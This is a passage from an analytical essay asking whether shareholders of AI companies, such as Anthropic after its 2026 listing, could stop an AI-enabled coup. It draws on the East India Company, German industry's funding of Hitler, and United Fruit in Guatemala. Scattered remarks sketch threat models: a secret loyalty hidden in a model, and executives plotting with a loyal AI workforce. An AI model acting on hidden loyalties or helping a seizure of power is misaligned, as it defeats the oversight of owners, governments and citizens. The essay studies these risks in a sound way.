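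But they would need to have their directors in place. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was vacant because a director had resigned in May. That left three directors from the trust and three others, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. A vote on his own dismissal would presumably count as a conflict, but a vote on whether to audit a model might not. The founders could also ask the employees to help overrule the trust. And if the chief executive refused to leave, the new board would depend on the people and AI systems in the data centres to carry out its orders.

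### What shareholders could still do in court

Shareholders who lose a vote keep their rights in court. Owners of non-voting shares have these rights too, so Amazon and Google could use them, and both companies can afford better lawyers than most savers can.

Under Delaware law, a shareholder can demand to inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The company has five business days to respond. If it refuses, the shareholder can sue, but has to show a credible basis for the suspicion. Such cases often last several months and can last more than a year. For example, some Facebook shareholders began asking for records after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal in the spring of 2018, and in May 2019 a judge ordered the company to hand some over.

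An inspection might not find much. Since a 2025 change in the law, shareholders have mostly been limited to formal documents, such as board minutes and the papers that directors received. A plotter would be unlikely to mention a secret loyalty in these. The evidence would be in the training data, the computer logs and the model itself, which shareholders ordinarily have no right to examine.

Shareholders can also bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors or executives on the company's behalf. Because the claim belongs to the company, they first have to ask the board to pursue it or convince a judge that asking would be pointless. A suit that survives the early stages commonly takes several years. Facebook shareholders' suit over the privacy scandal ended in a settlement in July 2025, just as the trial was starting and about seven years after the scandal.

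Anthropic's shareholders have another ground to sue because the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct, and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Shareholders of a listed company who together own $2 million of its stock can sue to enforce this duty, so 200 people with $10,000 each would have enough. A coup would plainly violate the duty, but the shareholders would still have to prove that somebody was planning one.

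Only an emergency order is fast enough to stop a plot that takes weeks. A Delaware judge can temporarily forbid an action within days, and can hold a full trial within months if the case is urgent. When Twitter sued Elon Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, the judge scheduled the trial for October. But shareholders who suspected a coup might have only a newspaper article as evidence, whereas Twitter had a signed contract.

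### The arguments over founder and trust control

The extra votes were meant to help shield the founders from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Anthropic has long defended concentrated control as necessary for its safety mission. Investors who want higher profits next year might object when a company delays a model to test it or refuses a lucrative customer. Popular AI also accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quicker returns.

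The founders' Class F share also stops anyone from buying enough shares on the stock exchange to control the general vote, and this matters more for coups. Without it, someone could get a majority of the Class A votes by buying about 4.7 billion shares, which would cost around $400 billion at the offer price. Fewer would probably be enough, since many small shareholders don't vote. Few people could afford this, but a state investment fund or a larger technology company might. A government in conflict with the company, as the Pentagon has been with Anthropic, might welcome a friendlier owner.

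The trust gives most of the board seats to people who neither run the company nor profit from it. Without it, a founder with Class F votes would have to answer only to the other founders. The founders can still win every general vote, but they don't choose most of the directors.

The most common complaint is that too few people have authority. Popular AI warns that a small group's judgments about safety, access and acceptable uses may shape Claude for years, and that neither buying shares nor subscribing would change this. The Next Web observes that the founders' votes and the trust both concentrate control at the top. Large investors have fought unequal voting rights for years, though Lichtenberg adds that the companies they most want to own especially favor such arrangements.

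Investors are unlikely to settle this dispute in the critics' favour. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years of trading, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These returns help explain why investors accept shares with so little power, but they have no bearing on the risk of a coup.

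Other critics are more worried about the trust. The law professor Jesse Fried, whose views Fortune (2026) reported in June, objects to guardians of a company's mission whom nobody can easily remove. By his reasoning, it was an advantage that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust at that time. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the trust opaque, and loops wanted Anthropic to publish the agreements that bind it.

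Fried's objection is hard to answer in the case of coups. If trustees joined a plot, somebody would need the power to remove them. But if investors could remove them easily, the trust would do little to stop a plot that promised to make investors rich. Anthropic has apparently given that power to the founders and employees together. This works only if the employees are independent of the founders and don't hold so much stock that they think like investors.

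Publishing the agreements would be much simpler and would have little downside for Anthropic. Outsiders could then check whether the trustees are free to act against the founders.

### Voting control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Unequal voting rights are normal among the companies that build the most advanced AI. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, each have a class of shares that carries ten votes per share and is held mostly by insiders. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, also has two share classes with different voting power. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, puts Mark Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes at about 60%.

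| Company | Who holds the decisive votes | Part of the general vote | Do they run the company? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, by majority | 50.1% | Yes, they include the chief executive and president |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 60% | Yes, as chief executive |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over 50% | No, though both are directors |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 79% before the merger with xAI | Yes, as chief executive |

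Outside shareholders would lose a contested vote at any of these companies, so the companies differ mainly in whether anyone else could stop the chief executive. At Meta, Zuckerberg can replace directors who oppose him. Musk's votes give him similar power at SpaceX. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has to keep the confidence of Page and Brin, who could act against him quickly because there are only two of them. If Page and Brin were the plotters, the other shareholders could not outvote them.

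Anthropic's chief executive faces more obstacles than Zuckerberg or Musk. He needs other founders' support to win a general vote, and the trust can elect a majority of the board against his wishes. Neither obstacle comes from wide share ownership. Anthropic already had the trust when it was private, and it could have required the founders to vote as a group without selling shares to the public.

### What the listing spread

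The listing gave many more people a claim on Anthropic's profits. They can sell this claim whenever the market is open, but they can't count on income from it soon. Most of the company still belongs to the founders, employees, business partners and early investors. As these holders sell over the coming years, the public's part of the profits will grow, but its part of the general vote can't rise above 49.9% while the founders' share exists.

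The listing also made more information public. In early October, loops had to work out by elimination that the trust had appointed one of the directors, because the announcement didn't mention it. Three weeks later, anyone could read in the S-1 who elects the board and how the founders' share works. As a listed company, Anthropic must now publish audited accounts, and it must generally disclose the departure of a director or chief executive within four business days. If the trust and the founders fought over the board, the public would probably find out within a week. No such rule requires Anthropic to tell shareholders what it trains its models to do.

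The power to choose the directors barely spread. It rests with the seven founders and the trustees, who numbered four when the company listed.

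## The East India Company: a widely held company that took over a state

The people who bought Anthropic's shares when it listed in November 2026 cannot outvote its founders. In the eighteenth century, the shareholders of the English East India Company elected all of its directors and could overrule them, but the company still took over a state. It began in 1600 as a London trading company with a royal charter and a monopoly of England's trade with Asia, and later charters let it raise its own army. Between 1757 and 1765, its officers in India overthrew the ruler of Bengal, the richest province of the Mughal Empire, and gained control of the province's taxes. Estimates of Bengal's population at the time range from 10 million to 30 million.

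### A vote for anyone with £500 of stock

Anyone could buy the company's stock. Robins (2012) explains in *The Corporation That Changed the World* that a shareholder needed stock with a face value of £500 to vote in the Court of Proprietors, the shareholders' assembly. Each qualified shareholder had one vote, however much stock they owned.

The proprietors met every quarter, and each April they elected 24 directors, who had to own at least £2,000 of stock. The directors chose a chairman and managed the business in weekly meetings, but the proprietors could overturn their decisions. Historian Huw Bowen's *The 'Little Parliament'* (1991) calls the proprietors' assembly the company's "ultimate sovereign body".

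Bowen counts 2,826 stock accounts in March 1773. Robins gives 2,153 shareholders at about the same time, perhaps because he includes only those with enough stock to vote. More than a fifth of the shareholders lived in the Netherlands. Large listed companies today have far more owners, but very few companies have divided votes as evenly as the East India Company did.

Until the 1750s, the shareholders seldom used this power. Bowen's *The Business of Empire* (2006) describes them as collecting their dividends and taking little interest in what the directors did, much like small shareholders today.

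The directors had less control over their staff in India than the shareholders had over the directors. A one-way voyage took about five months (Srivastava, 2022, *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*). The directors sent detailed orders about the weave, colour and stiffness of the cloth they wanted, but let local officials decide how to deal with Indian rulers. These officials earned small salaries and made their fortunes by trading on their own account, so a war could make them rich even if the company lost money on it.

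### How Clive won Bengal before London could reply

Bengal's ruler, the nawab, governed in the name of the Mughal emperor in Delhi. The emperor had exempted the company's exports from customs duty in 1717, but its officials abused the exemption by using it for their private trade and selling it to local merchants. The nawab Siraj-ud-Daula demanded that they stop this and demolish their new fortifications. When they refused, he captured their settlement at Calcutta in June 1756.

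The company's council in Madras, another of its Indian settlements, sent an expedition under Robert Clive, a clerk turned soldier. On 13 October 1756, it instructed him to retake Calcutta and to join forces with anyone in Bengal who was unhappy with the nawab or had a claim to his throne. Two days earlier, Clive had written to a committee of directors in London that he expected to do more than recapture the town. If letters took five months each way, his would have arrived in March 1757, and an immediate reply would have reached India in August.

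By then Clive had won. He retook Calcutta early in 1757 and conspired with the general Mir Jafar and some of Bengal's leading financiers. The plot had divided the leaders of the nawab's army, and at Plassey on 23 June, Clive's 3,000 troops defeated its force of perhaps 50,000. Clive made Mir Jafar nawab. The company received about £2.5 million and land around Calcutta, and Clive himself received £234,000. News of the victory reached London in February 1758, more than seven months later.

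Over the next few years, company officials made and removed nawabs as it suited them. They deposed Mir Jafar in 1760, then went to war with his successor, who had abolished customs duties for everybody and so made their exemption worthless. The company won another victory in 1764, and on 12 August 1765 the defeated emperor, persuaded by Clive, granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Clive expected a surplus of about £1.65 million a year, more than the company's total annual exports from Asia had been worth.

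Clive also made this decision, though it would not have surprised everyone in London. He had told the statesman William Pitt in January 1759 that the emperor had offered him the revenues and that he had declined for the time being. The shareholders learned of the grant only afterwards. Bowen (1987), in *Lord Clive and Speculation in East India Company Stock, 1766*, shows that the ship with the news left Calcutta on 2 October 1765 and that a messenger reached London on 19 April 1766. The shareholders' next quarterly meeting was in June, ten months after the grant.

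In April 1765, Clive wrote from Madras to one of his agents, partly in the company's secret code, with instructions to buy company stock. The letter arrived in March 1766, a few weeks before the public news, and his agents eventually borrowed £54,600 to buy shares for him. One biographer thought Clive wanted the shares for their votes, but the historian Lucy Sutherland disputed this. Bowen used the agents' records to trace the size of the speculation.

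### Manufactured votes and higher dividends

Clive had already shown how to get round the rule of one vote per person. After Plassey, Mir Jafar had given him the rent on land that the company held, so the company had to pay its own employee about £30,000 a year. Laurence Sulivan, who led the directors, stopped the payments in 1763. Clive responded by splitting his stock into £500 parcels and putting them in the names of friends who would vote for him. This way, a person with £10,000 of stock could turn one vote into 20.

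Clive created more than 220 votes, which would have taken at least £110,000 of stock, and Sulivan's side created another 160. If all these votes were cast, they made up over a quarter of the roughly 1,400 votes in the election of March 1763. Sulivan narrowly won that year, but in April 1764 the shareholders removed him, restored Clive's income for ten years and sent Clive back to govern Bengal. Bowen considers Sutherland's *The East India Company in Eighteenth-Century Politics* (1952) the definitive account of this struggle.

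News of the revenue grant shifted the contest to dividends. A holder of £500 of stock received £30 a year at the old rate of 6% and would receive £62.50 at 12.5%. Robins describes how speculators bought stock in the summer of 1766 to form a majority for a higher dividend, which the directors opposed.

| Vote | Annual dividend | Circumstances |
|---|---:|---|
| June 1766 | 6% | The directors defeated a motion for 8% |
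| September 1766 | 10% | The shareholders outvoted the directors |
| May 1767 | 12.5% | Parliament then imposed a limit of 10% |
| December 1769 | 11% | The government had agreed to raise the limit to 12.5% |
| September 1770 | 12% | Bengal was starving, but London did not yet know |
| March 1771 | 12.5% | The first reports of famine had reached London in December |
| December 1772 | 6% | The company could not pay its debts |

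The shareholders confirmed the 1767 dividend increase at three further meetings, according to the title of the East India Company's *A protest against rescinding the East India dividend*, a pamphlet from that year. They had also rejected the directors' plan to give the Crown the surplus from Bengal in exchange for a longer charter and a permanent 15% dividend, because they thought it gave the state too much. The government settled for £400,000 a year.

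The famine is the most troubling test of what these owners wanted. Drought began in Bengal in 1769, and between 1.2 million and 10 million people died. The company kept collecting taxes and even raised the rate, while some of its officials bought rice and sold it at famine prices. The shareholders could not have known this when they voted in September 1770. By March 1771, London magazines were describing the famine, and the shareholders raised the dividend again. Some may have doubted the reports or not blamed the company for the deaths. But there is little sign that owning the company led them to use their votes to protect the people it ruled.

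Parliament also tried to stop people from splitting stock to create extra votes. From 1767, shareholders had to hold their stock for six months before they could vote. Splitting continued and, according to Robins, was worst in the April 1769 election. The delay probably hindered late buyers more than rich men who could plan ahead.

### Orders that officials in India ignored

The directors and shareholders objected to some of what Clive and his colleagues did. After Plassey, the directors complained that Clive seemed "so thoroughly possessed with military ideas as to forget your employers are merchants". In 1764, the shareholders forbade officials to accept gifts. The Calcutta council nevertheless took £114,000 in gifts when it installed another nawab in February 1765.

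Clive returned to Calcutta that May, supposedly to end such corruption. By August he had set up the Society of Trade, which gave about 60 senior officials a monopoly on Bengal's trade in salt, tobacco and betel nut. He took the largest holding himself. The directors forbade the Society when they found out in 1766, but it did not close until September 1768.

In 1769, the company sent three supervisors to control its staff in India, but their ship sank with everyone aboard. A later attempt in Madras shows that distance was only part of the problem. The governor there, George Pigot, tried to stop officials from using the revenues of a neighbouring kingdom to repay private loans. A majority of his own council arrested him, and he died in captivity in 1777. Those responsible were only fined £1,000.

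Outsiders had slightly more success in punishing individuals. Clive's successor, Harry Verelst, imprisoned four Armenian merchants without charge in 1768. Two of them sailed to England to sue him, and by 1777 he had to pay three of the men £9,700 in damages. But when the chairman of a House of Commons committee accused Clive in May 1773 of taking public property for himself, Clive's allies obtained a motion praising his services.

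### How far London was in control

Historians disagree about whether the company's leaders in London wanted an empire. Bowen's *The Business of Empire* maintains that they always opposed taking more territory. The company's secretary told the Commons in 1767, "We don't want conquest and power". Robins, however, thinks that Clive's actions were consistent with the directors' long-standing instructions to secure the company's possessions.

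Philip Stern's *The Company-State* (2011) finds that the East India Company was levying taxes, founding colonies and making war well before Plassey, so it did not suddenly turn from a trading company into a government there. By the late 1680s, it was at war with both Siam and the nawab of Bengal, as Peers (2012) notes in a review of the book.

Srivastava examined the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. They show that the company treated its right to govern as a privilege from the Crown and Parliament until it conquered Bengal, and then began to claim the right as its own. Both the directors in London and the officials in India made this claim, which makes it harder to see the directors as unwilling rulers.

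These findings can be reconciled, because the directors could sincerely oppose a new war and still defend their right to whatever the last one had won. None of these historians shows that the directors ordered Clive to overthrow the nawab. But the directors had given ambitious men an army, wide discretion and a private interest in using both, and the company kept the state that those men seized.

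### Debt brings in Parliament

Debt curbed the company more than its shareholders did. According to Bowen, its net revenue from Bengal's territory rose from £606,000 in 1764–65 to £2.55 million two years later, then fell to £2.01 million by 1770–71. By then it was spending £3.2 million a year in Bengal, about a third of it on the army. The company filled part of the gap by borrowing from its own officials in India, who lent it their private profits in return for bills that it had to pay in London.

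In June 1772, a London banker fled his creditors, and about 30 banks failed within three weeks. The East India Company owed more than £1.5 million on its bills and nearly £1 million in taxes. It borrowed from the Bank of England in July, and in August the directors secretly told the government that they needed at least another £1 million. Shareholders learned how serious the trouble was only when the news leaked in September, even though many of them lived in the same city as the directors.

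A few well-informed shareholders were better at uncovering a financial fraud in London, in a market the shareholders understood. They questioned the directors persistently in the assembly and exposed a group who had been speculating in the company's stock in 1771 and 1772. The scandal ruined the chairman, Sir George Colebrooke.

Parliament lent the company £1.4 million in 1773 and limited its dividend to 6% until the company repaid the loan. The Regulating Act of the same year created a governor-general for the company's Indian territories, with a council of five in Calcutta. Parliament chose three of the members. Ministers gained the right to read the letters arriving from India.

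Parliament also took votes away from small shareholders, because many people blamed the assembly for the company's disorder. It doubled the stock needed for a vote to £1,000, which disenfranchised 1,246 of the 2,153 shareholders, or 58%. Shareholders with £10,000 now had four votes, but they could still get more by splitting the stock among ten friends, who would have ten votes between them. Only a quarter of the directors would face election each year. Lord North, the prime minister, hoped that richer voters would behave with more integrity, but Robins thinks the change made it easier for men who had grown rich in India to take over the company.

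The India Act of 1784 went further by putting the company's political and military decisions under a board of government ministers and ending the shareholders' power to overrule the directors on those decisions. Investors gave up much of their voting control but kept their economic ownership, and they benefited from the arrangement because the government increasingly guaranteed their dividends.

Bengal did not regain its independence when Parliament made the company answer to the British state. The company fought more wars under governors-general, and by 1818 it ruled much of India directly or indirectly. The British state governed India through the company until 1858.

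### Conquest abroad and a coup at home

The company's takeover of Bengal is imperfect evidence about AI-enabled coups because Bengal was a foreign state. The company's shareholders in London and Amsterdam lost none of their rights, but shareholders in an AI company might lose theirs if its leaders seized their country. Shareholders would therefore probably accept a coup at home less readily than the dividend votes suggest. The votes are more relevant to an AI company's foreign shareholders, or to a company that helps overthrow a government abroad.

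The British state also survived and disciplined the company. Some people feared for it, and in 1767 the *Gentleman's Magazine* asked whether the company's new wealth would lead to freedom or slavery in Britain. But Parliament could still refuse the company a loan or a new charter. By contrast, the plotters of an AI-enabled coup would try to capture the government that could otherwise restrain them, much as Clive removed the nawab who had tried to enforce Bengal's customs rules.

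News travelled by ship, too slowly for the shareholders to stop Clive at Plassey or refuse the revenues before he accepted them. But slow news does not explain why shareholders voted for higher dividends after they had heard about the famine. News now travels in seconds, so an AI company's owners could react much sooner to a plot they could see. However, faster communication would not reveal a secret loyalty that plotters had hidden in a model.

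Clive also needed many more people than a plotter with advanced AI would. Only about a third of his soldiers at Plassey were British, and he depended on a general in the enemy's army. One of the conspirators, the merchant Amir Chand, threatened to reveal the plot unless he received 5% of Bengal's treasury, so Clive deceived him with a forged treaty. Siraj-ud-Daula discovered the conspiracy anyway but tried to make peace with the plotters instead of arresting them. If a company's chief executive plotted with a loyal AI workforce, the owners and the government would have fewer chances to discover the plot.

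## Companies that backed seizures of power in Germany, Guatemala and Chile

The East India Company took over Bengal with its own army. In the twentieth century, companies more often helped somebody else seize power, by giving money to a politician or pressing their own government to act. On the government route to an AI-enabled coup, a company might similarly supply a president with models that obey him. If wide ownership made companies less willing to help, widely held companies should have a better record than those owned by one family or the state. Germany in 1933 had large companies of all three kinds, and leaders from each kind of company attended the same meeting.

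### The meeting of 20 February 1933

President Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933. Only two other members of the cabinet were Nazis, and the government had no majority in parliament, so it called an election for 5 March. Hermann Göring, a Nazi minister who also presided over parliament, invited leading industrialists to his official residence in Berlin on 20 February. In his telegram to the arms manufacturer Gustav Krupp, which the Mazal Library reproduces, Göring promised that the chancellor would explain his policies, but he didn't mention money.

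About 25 industrialists came. Georg von Schnitzler, who sat on the management board of the chemical company IG Farben, described the evening in the *Affidavit of Georg von Schnitzler* (November 1945). He had expected Göring, but Hitler walked in, shook hands with everybody and spoke at length about the danger of communism. *Betting on Hitler* (Ferguson and Voth, 2008) reports that Hitler also declared private enterprise incompatible with democracy.

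Krupp, who headed the national association of industry, thanked Hitler on behalf of the guests. In his memorandum, which the Nuernberg Military Tribunal published, he recorded telling Hitler that business could flourish only in a politically strong and independent state. After Hitler left, Göring asked for money. He said industrialists would find the sacrifice easier if they realised that the coming election would "surely be the last one for the next ten years", and probably for the next hundred.

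Hjalmar Schacht, a former head of the central bank, then proposed an election fund of 3 million Reichsmarks for Hitler's party and its nationalist allies. The companies paid in a little over 2 million. A bank statement in the records of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal shows large transfers from the fund to Rudolf Hess, one of Hitler's closest associates. It also shows a payment of 300,000 Reichsmarks from the coal companies' association on 13 March, eight days after the election.

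By then the government had used a fire at the parliament building to suspend civil liberties and crack down on the Communists. The Nazis won 44% of the vote and, with their allies, a majority. On 23 March parliament allowed the government to make laws without constitutional constraints, and by the summer no other party remained. This was close to an executive coup. The industrialists had paid for an election campaign after Göring told them there would be no more elections after it.

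### One owner at Krupp, half a million at IG Farben

Large German companies had a management board, which ran the business, and a supervisory board, which appointed the managers and could dismiss them. At Krupp, according to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Bertha Krupp owned all but five of the shares, and those five existed only to satisfy the law. Her husband Gustav represented her and chaired the supervisory board. No other owner could have objected when he offered Hitler his support, and the company made a substantial contribution to the fund.

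IG Farben had about half a million shareholders. They elected the supervisory board at an annual meeting, but the Nuernberg Military Tribunal found that the people who attended were usually financial representatives of groups of shareholders. *Limits of control*, a study of German companies between 1869 and 1945, explains that most German shares were bearer shares, which belonged to whoever held the certificate. Shareholders had to register only if they came to a general meeting, and they could transfer their votes to a bank. A few institutions could therefore cast the votes of many savers, much as large fund managers do today.

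Having half a million owners did not make IG Farben more cautious than Krupp. According to an opinion in the IG Farben case at the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, the company paid 400,000 Reichsmarks, about a fifth of the fund. That appears to have been the largest single contribution.

The shareholders had little chance of finding out. Von Schnitzler swore that his colleagues Carl Bosch and Hermann Schmitz kept all payments to political parties to themselves and insisted on secrecy. He said that Bosch shrugged when he reported on the meeting, and that he never learned whether the company had paid anything. He guessed that its share would have been about a tenth of the fund. American prosecutors, who later put him on trial, were gathering evidence at the time, so he had reason to distance himself from the gift. But if his account is even roughly true, a board member who had attended the meeting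 didn't know whether the company paid, and shareholders were even less likely to know.

The company later made such payments more routinely. Between 1933 and 1944 it gave 40 million Reichsmarks to Hitler and the Nazi party, some of it in compulsory levies. According to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, an internal committee approved the contributions and reported them to the management board or its working committee. The shareholders had no part in this procedure.

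They would have had little financial reason to complain about the first gift anyway, since 400,000 Reichsmarks divided among half a million people is 0.80 each. Anyone who wanted to stop the payment would have had to care about what the money funded, and then persuade the banks that held the other votes.

Two companies are too few to show that ownership makes no difference. Ferguson and Voth found Nazi ties at many more companies, but did not sort them by how widely their shares were held. The companies with ties were worth, on average, five times as much as the others. Bigger companies usually have more shareholders, so this finding gives no sign that having many owners restrained managers. It also doesn't show that having many owners encouraged them, because bigger companies also have more to gain from political influence.

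Some business leaders at first refused to back Hitler. In late 1932, his supporters asked Hamburg's businessmen to sign a petition urging Hindenburg to make him chancellor, and executives from the city's major shipping companies declined. *Against the mainstream* (Bel, 2010), a history of Nazi privatisation, reports that Hamburg's shipowners eventually joined the Nazi Party as a group. The head of the city's oldest shipping company later said they had joined to keep the party from interfering in their business.

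### A steel trust that the state controlled

The German state acquired a controlling interest in Vereinigte Stahlwerke (United Steelworks), the country's largest steel producer, less than a year before Hitler took office. The company was a trust that made about 40% of Germany's steel and mined more than a quarter of its hard coal. The government gained control in 1932 by buying a large block of shares in Gelsenkirchen, a mining company that was the strongest firm in the trust. Bel reports that it paid 364% of the shares' market value. Writers have explained the purchase as an attempt to control the trust, a way of making taxpayers bear its losses, or a defence against a foreign buyer.

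The state's 52% interest did not keep the trust's leaders away from Hitler. Albert Vögler, who ran the management board, attended the meeting in Göring's house. Fritz Thyssen, who chaired the supervisory board, had been one of Hitler's earliest backers in big business. The governments of 1932 might have used their majority to replace both men, but they had bought the shares during an economic collapse and did not last long.

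When Hitler's government took office on 30 January 1933, it gained control of the state's shares in the steel trust. A democratic government might have used those shares to restrain the trust, but Hitler, whom the trust's leaders were supporting, now controlled them. The same could happen to a public stake in an AI company whenever a government changes.

The new government gave up its majority in the trust. A reorganisation soon cut the state's holding to less than 25%, too little for any special rights under German law, and in 1936 the state sold its remaining shares for about 100 million Reichsmarks. It also sold the holdings in the big banks that it had acquired after the banking crash of 1931.

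| Bank | State's holding before the sales | Shares sold, in Reichsmarks | Years of sale |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Deutsche Bank | 38.5% | 50 million | 1935–37 |
| Commerzbank | 71% | 57 million | 1936–37 |
| Dresdner Bank | 97% | 141 million | 1936–37 |

Deutsche Bank sold 35 million Reichsmarks' worth of these shares to its own clients. Bel concludes that the government wanted to raise money, partly to pay for rearmament, and to win political support. It could sell the shares without giving up control because a 1934 banking law gave it tight control over private banks. More of the banking system passed into private ownership while political power became more concentrated.

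Banks could vote their customers' shares, so a state that controlled the banks could in principle also have influenced votes at companies in which it owned nothing. Bel notes that historians found little state interference at Deutsche Bank but a great deal at Dresdner Bank.

### How economists measure what shareholders gained

A rising share price does not show that shareholders profited from a political event, because the whole market may have been rising. An event study tries to separate the two. It takes a period before the event and estimates how a company's shares usually move with the market. It then uses this relationship to predict their return around the event, and subtracts the prediction from what actually happened:

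abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the return the share tends to earn when the market doesn't move, and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market rises by 1% in a day, the share should rise by 1.2%. If the share actually rises by 5%, its abnormal return is 3.8%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days, which allows for news that reaches investors gradually.

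The method works only if no other news about the company arrives at the same time. It also measures what investors expected a company to earn, and they may have been wrong.

### What investors paid for ties to Hitler

Ferguson and Voth used a related method. They compared companies that had ties to the Nazis with companies that did not, rather than predicting each share's return from its own past. Their sample covers 751 companies on the Berlin stock exchange between April 1932 and May 1933, with prices from about the tenth of each month.

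"Betting on Hitler" counts a business leader as connected if he had given money to the Nazi Party, Hitler or Göring, or had provided political support at a crucial moment. Signing the petition to Hindenburg was enough, as was belonging to or financing one of two circles that advised the Nazis on economic policy. A company counts as connected if such a person sat on its managing or supervisory board. By this measure, 115 companies were connected, and they made up more than half of the stock market by value.

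Between 10 January and 10 March 1933, shares in connected companies rose by about 7.2% on average, while shares in other companies rose by 0.2%. The gap grew to 8.4% after Ferguson and Voth allowed for differences in size and dividends. The two groups had shown no reliable difference over the preceding two months. The monthly figures follow Hitler's political fortunes quite closely.

| Period, from the 10th to the 10th | What happened | Return of connected companies relative to others |
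|---|---|---:|
| July to August 1932 | The Nazis won 37% of the vote | +4.9% |
| August to September 1932 | Talks on making Hitler chancellor failed | −2.6% |
| December 1932 to January 1933 | Hitler was still out of office | +0.4% |
| January to February 1933 | Hitler became chancellor | +1.9% |
| February to March 1933 | The crackdown and the last contested election | +4.5% |
| March to April 1933 | The enabling law and the boycott of Jewish shops | −1.2% |

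The December and March figures are too small to distinguish from zero. The largest gain of 1933 came in the month when it became clear that Hitler's government would be authoritarian and would last. Investors had been doubtful in early February, when Hitler led a weak coalition that might have fallen like its predecessors.

Arms manufacturers' shares might have risen because investors expected rearmament, but accounting for this barely changes the result. Ferguson and Voth also controlled for more than 73,000 combinations of other factors, such as industry, region and company size, and the estimated gain stayed between about 6% and 11%.

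An estimated 86 million Reichsmarks of the rise in IG Farben's value came from its Nazi ties, while its gift to the Nazis was 400,000. The average shareholder would have gained 172 Reichsmarks, and their part of the gift was 0.80. This comparison overstates the return on the gift, because the estimate covers all of the company's ties and not just its donations. Still, it suggests that the executives had not acted against their shareholders' financial interests.

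These investors are more like shareholders facing an AI-enabled coup at home than the East India Company's shareholders were, because most of them presumably lived in the country whose democracy was ending. They were losing their own political rights, yet they paid more for shares in companies with ties to Hitler, who was taking those rights away. This shows that helping to end a democracy did not lower a company's share price. The investors did not necessarily approve of Hitler, since someone who detested him might still have expected his friends to prosper, and a price depends only on the people who trade.

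Some owners lost money. Shares in Jewish-owned companies did nearly 7% worse than other shares between January and May, although this estimate is less certain. Most of the loss came after the boycott of Jewish shops began in April, so investors seem to have been slow to take the threat seriously. Even Thyssen, who had gained from his early support for Hitler, lost his fortune to the state after he broke with Hitler and fled in 1939.

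Ferguson and Voth mention no shareholder protests at any of the connected companies, though they were not looking for them. After March 1933, anyone who objected at a company meeting would have been opposing the government as well as the managers.

### Whether business money brought Hitler to power

The price gains show that ties to Hitler became valuable, but they don't show that companies put him in office. The historian Henry Turner argued in *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985) that they did not. As Ferguson and Voth summarise his argument, large companies rarely gave the Nazis money before 1933, and only a handful of prominent businessmen made substantial donations. The party largely financed itself. Companies that did contribute often hedged by giving to several right-wing parties.

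Most historians have accepted a version of this view, but Schönbach (2024) disputes it in *Hitler and the German Coal Industrialists*. He contends that coal industry leaders supported and financed Hitler between 1926 and 1933, drawing on company archives that earlier historians could use only partly or not at all. Turner had treated these leaders as comparatively minor figures, but Schönbach points out that their association's board included Vögler, Thyssen and other heads of the largest steel groups. He counts six of Germany's 19 leading industrialists among them.

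His evidence about who these men were is convincing, but a man's importance in industry doesn't show how much his money mattered to the party. Ferguson and Voth's results don't show this either. They count companies as connected to the party even if the only tie was a donation at the meeting in February 1933, when Hitler was already chancellor. Leaving out these companies lowers the estimated gain to 6.5%, so investors valued the other ties too, but they may have valued a director's friendship with Göring whether or not it had helped the Nazis to win.

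The disagreement affects how much shareholders could have prevented. If Turner is right, owners who blocked every company donation before 1933 would have made little difference, because the party was raising its own money. If Schönbach is right, owners who restrained a few coal and steel companies might have weakened the party considerably. The February fund could have mattered under either account. The party was short of money for a campaign in which it had the police on its side, and the industrialists' support was "undoubtedly a factor" in Hitler's seizure and consolidation of power, according to the opinion in the IG Farben case.

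### United Fruit and the coup in Guatemala

The United Fruit Company of Boston grew bananas across Central America and was Guatemala's largest landowner. Its shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange. In 1952 Jacobo Árbenz, Guatemala's elected president, began a land reform that let the government take uncultivated land from large estates and pay for it with bonds. The government based the payment on the value owners had declared for tax, and United Fruit had declared a low value. For one large tract the government offered about $600,000, while the US State Department demanded almost $16 million on the company's behalf.

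United Fruit hired lobbyists in Washington and the publicist Edward Bernays, who worked to convince American journalists that Árbenz was leading Guatemala towards communism. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) first planned to overthrow him in 1952. United Fruit was to provide a ship for the weapons, but the plan leaked and officials cancelled the operation. President Eisenhower's administration approved a new plan in August 1953.

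In June 1954 Carlos Castillo Armas, an exiled officer, crossed into Guatemala with a few hundred men. A CIA radio station reported that a much larger rebel force was advancing. Guatemala's officers feared that the United States would invade if they defeated him, so most would not fight, and Árbenz resigned within ten days. The coup succeeded much as Naunihal Singh describes, by persuading soldiers that the other side was bound to win. The new government returned United Fruit's land.

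Historians disagree about how much United Fruit's lobbying mattered, because officials in Washington had their own fears of communism. The US government did not always side with the company. Within days of Árbenz's fall, the Justice Department sued it for monopolising the banana trade, and the settlement in 1958 required it to give up part of its business.

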